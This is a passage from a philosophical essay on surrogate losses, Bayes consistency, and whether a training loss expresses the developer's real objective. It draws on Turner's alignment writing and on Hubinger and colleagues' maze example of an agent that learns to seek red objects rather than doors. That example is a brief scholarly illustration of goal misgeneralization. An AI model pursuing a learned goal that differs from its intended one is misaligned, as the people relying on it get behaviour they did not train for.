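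One could object that accuracy and loss are more closely connected than colour and shape. Both depend on the margin, and accuracy is a coarser description of it. Sometimes the coarser description identifies the cause. A 7-millimetre ball passes through a 10-millimetre hole because it is narrower than the hole, and its exact width doesn't matter. Similarly, one might say that training selects for correct predictions, whatever their exact margins.

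For convex surrogates, though, the condition that ensures consistency also makes the loss depend on the size of the margin as well as on whether the prediction is correct. Bartlett and colleagues' condition requires the loss to have a negative slope at a margin of zero, so the loss must keep falling just above zero, where predictions are already correct.

Gradient descent also differs from a sorting toy because it repeatedly changes one model instead of choosing among finished ones. Some philosophers question the filter picture even for evolution. *From Toys to Games*, for example, is subtitled "Overcoming the View of Natural Selection as a Filter". The toy better describes choosing among saved versions of a network by validation error. There, a lower error rate directly causes the developer to keep a version, so the selection is for accuracy on the validation set.

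The same thing can happen when researchers choose methods. Campolo observes that machine-learning papers routinely report error rates, and quotes one about classifying images into 1,000 categories. That paper reports an error rate of 37.5% for the network's first guess and 17.0% for its best five. If researchers adopt the methods with the lowest reported error rates, they select for accuracy, even though each training run selects for something else.

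A sceptic could doubt that these causal claims are objective. *does teleology hang on in venice*, a blog post about evolution, argues that talk of "selection for" a trait usually reflects our own dispositions, because we rarely know enough about the organisms to justify it. This matters less for gradient descent, since the code specifies which loss supplies the gradient. The doubt is stronger for the claim that gradient descent selects for accuracy, which may reflect only that people look at accuracy.

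We can know what training selects for without knowing what a model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze where every door is red. The reward doesn't depend on colour, so training selects for reaching doors. But the agent might have learned to go to red objects, which would show only in a maze with blue doors.

### Whether a loss has to express a goal

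Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, questions whether a loss has to express what people want. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, an essay from late 2022, Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. Each update changes the network a little, and what matters is the network that results.

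Turner's example is a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs. At first the trainer gives it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake, but the treats make further progress more likely.

Such a reward isn't consistent for the trainer's aim. If the trainer never changed the rule, the dog could earn every treat by lifting its paws an inch, without ever standing up. The method works because the trainer changes the reward as the dog improves. So it seems a training signal can serve a purpose without being consistent for it. Long and Servedio's experiment supports the same conclusion for classification, since linear classifiers trained with the inconsistent Crammer-Singer loss were more accurate than those trained with a consistent one.

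A comment in the online discussion *the loss function doesn't capture what you really want* applies the view to a loss for classifying small greyscale images. According to the comment, the loss doesn't represent people's desire for good classification, and can be aligned with that desire only in the sense that its updates tend to push networks towards classifying well. On this view, the mistake in the argument from consistency is to assume that the loss must have a real objective, whether the surrogate or the target.

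The view is less useful where the minimum fully determines the result. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector has exactly one minimum, and any good optimiser finds it, so describing the individual updates doesn't help predict the final model. For large networks, or for separable data without a penalty, many models can have almost the same loss, and the updates help determine which one training produces.

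Turner reports that Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compares the idea that training optimises a network for low loss to Newtonian mechanics, and compares the idea that training applies a series of updates to the network to quantum mechanics. The first idea is easier to use but less faithful to the underlying process, and people who use it should know where it fails. Bayes consistency belongs with the first idea, because it concerns only what happens as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. Examples from classification are little evidence for or against Turner's larger argument, which is about the motives of advanced AI agents.

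### The target as an explanation

The inference from consistency to the target being the real objective is more plausible as an explanation of why people use the surrogate than as a deduction. People minimise the logistic loss because doing so tends to produce accurate classifiers, and consistency helps explain why it does. *Optimization for Training Deep Models* gives this kind of explanation when it says that a model that estimates class probabilities well can pick the classes with the least expected error. People who wanted accuracy would replace a surrogate that stopped producing accurate classifiers, but most of them wouldn't mind if an accurate classifier had a high surrogate loss. The target therefore explains why they use the surrogate, and not the other way round, which is a good reason to call the target the real objective.

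Some research fits this account. After Yang and Koyejo found that several surrogates for top-k classification were inconsistent, Finocchiaro and co-workers kept the target and constructed a consistent surrogate.

People adopted the support vector machine and AdaBoost before anyone had proved them consistent. Bartlett and colleagues cite papers from 1995 for the support vector machine and 1997 for AdaBoost, but most of the consistency results they list date from 2004 and 2005. Consistency may explain why the methods worked and why people kept using them, but it wasn't known early enough to explain why people first chose them.

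Researchers don't reliably replace inconsistent surrogates either. They widely use the Lovász hinge for image segmentation, although it is usually inconsistent for the intended target. And in the linear example where a consistent surrogate leads to a 90% error rate, anyone who measured the errors would want a different loss or class of functions. People replace methods that perform badly on the target. This supports the claim that they intend to minimise the target, but consistency is only one reason to expect a surrogate to perform well.

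Surrogates also have benefits that consistency doesn't describe, such as limiting overfitting. The same textbook chapter notes that training with the log-likelihood keeps pushing the classes apart after the training error reaches zero, which often lowers the test error further.

Consistency could still be evidence of what someone wants, but its strength depends on how often people with other goals would choose the same loss. Suppose half of a group of developers want accurate labels and half want accurate probabilities. Of those who want labels, 80% use the logistic loss and 20% use the hinge loss. Of those who want probabilities, 99% use the logistic loss and 1% use the hinge loss. If we learn that a developer used the hinge loss, the probability that they wanted labels rises from 50% to about 95%. If they used the logistic loss, it falls to about 45%.

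Both losses are consistent for the error rate, so consistency can't explain why the hinge loss is stronger evidence that a developer wants a low error rate. It is stronger because it is a poor choice for someone who wants probabilities. The measure a developer uses to decide when to stop training or which model to keep is often better evidence of their aim than the training loss.
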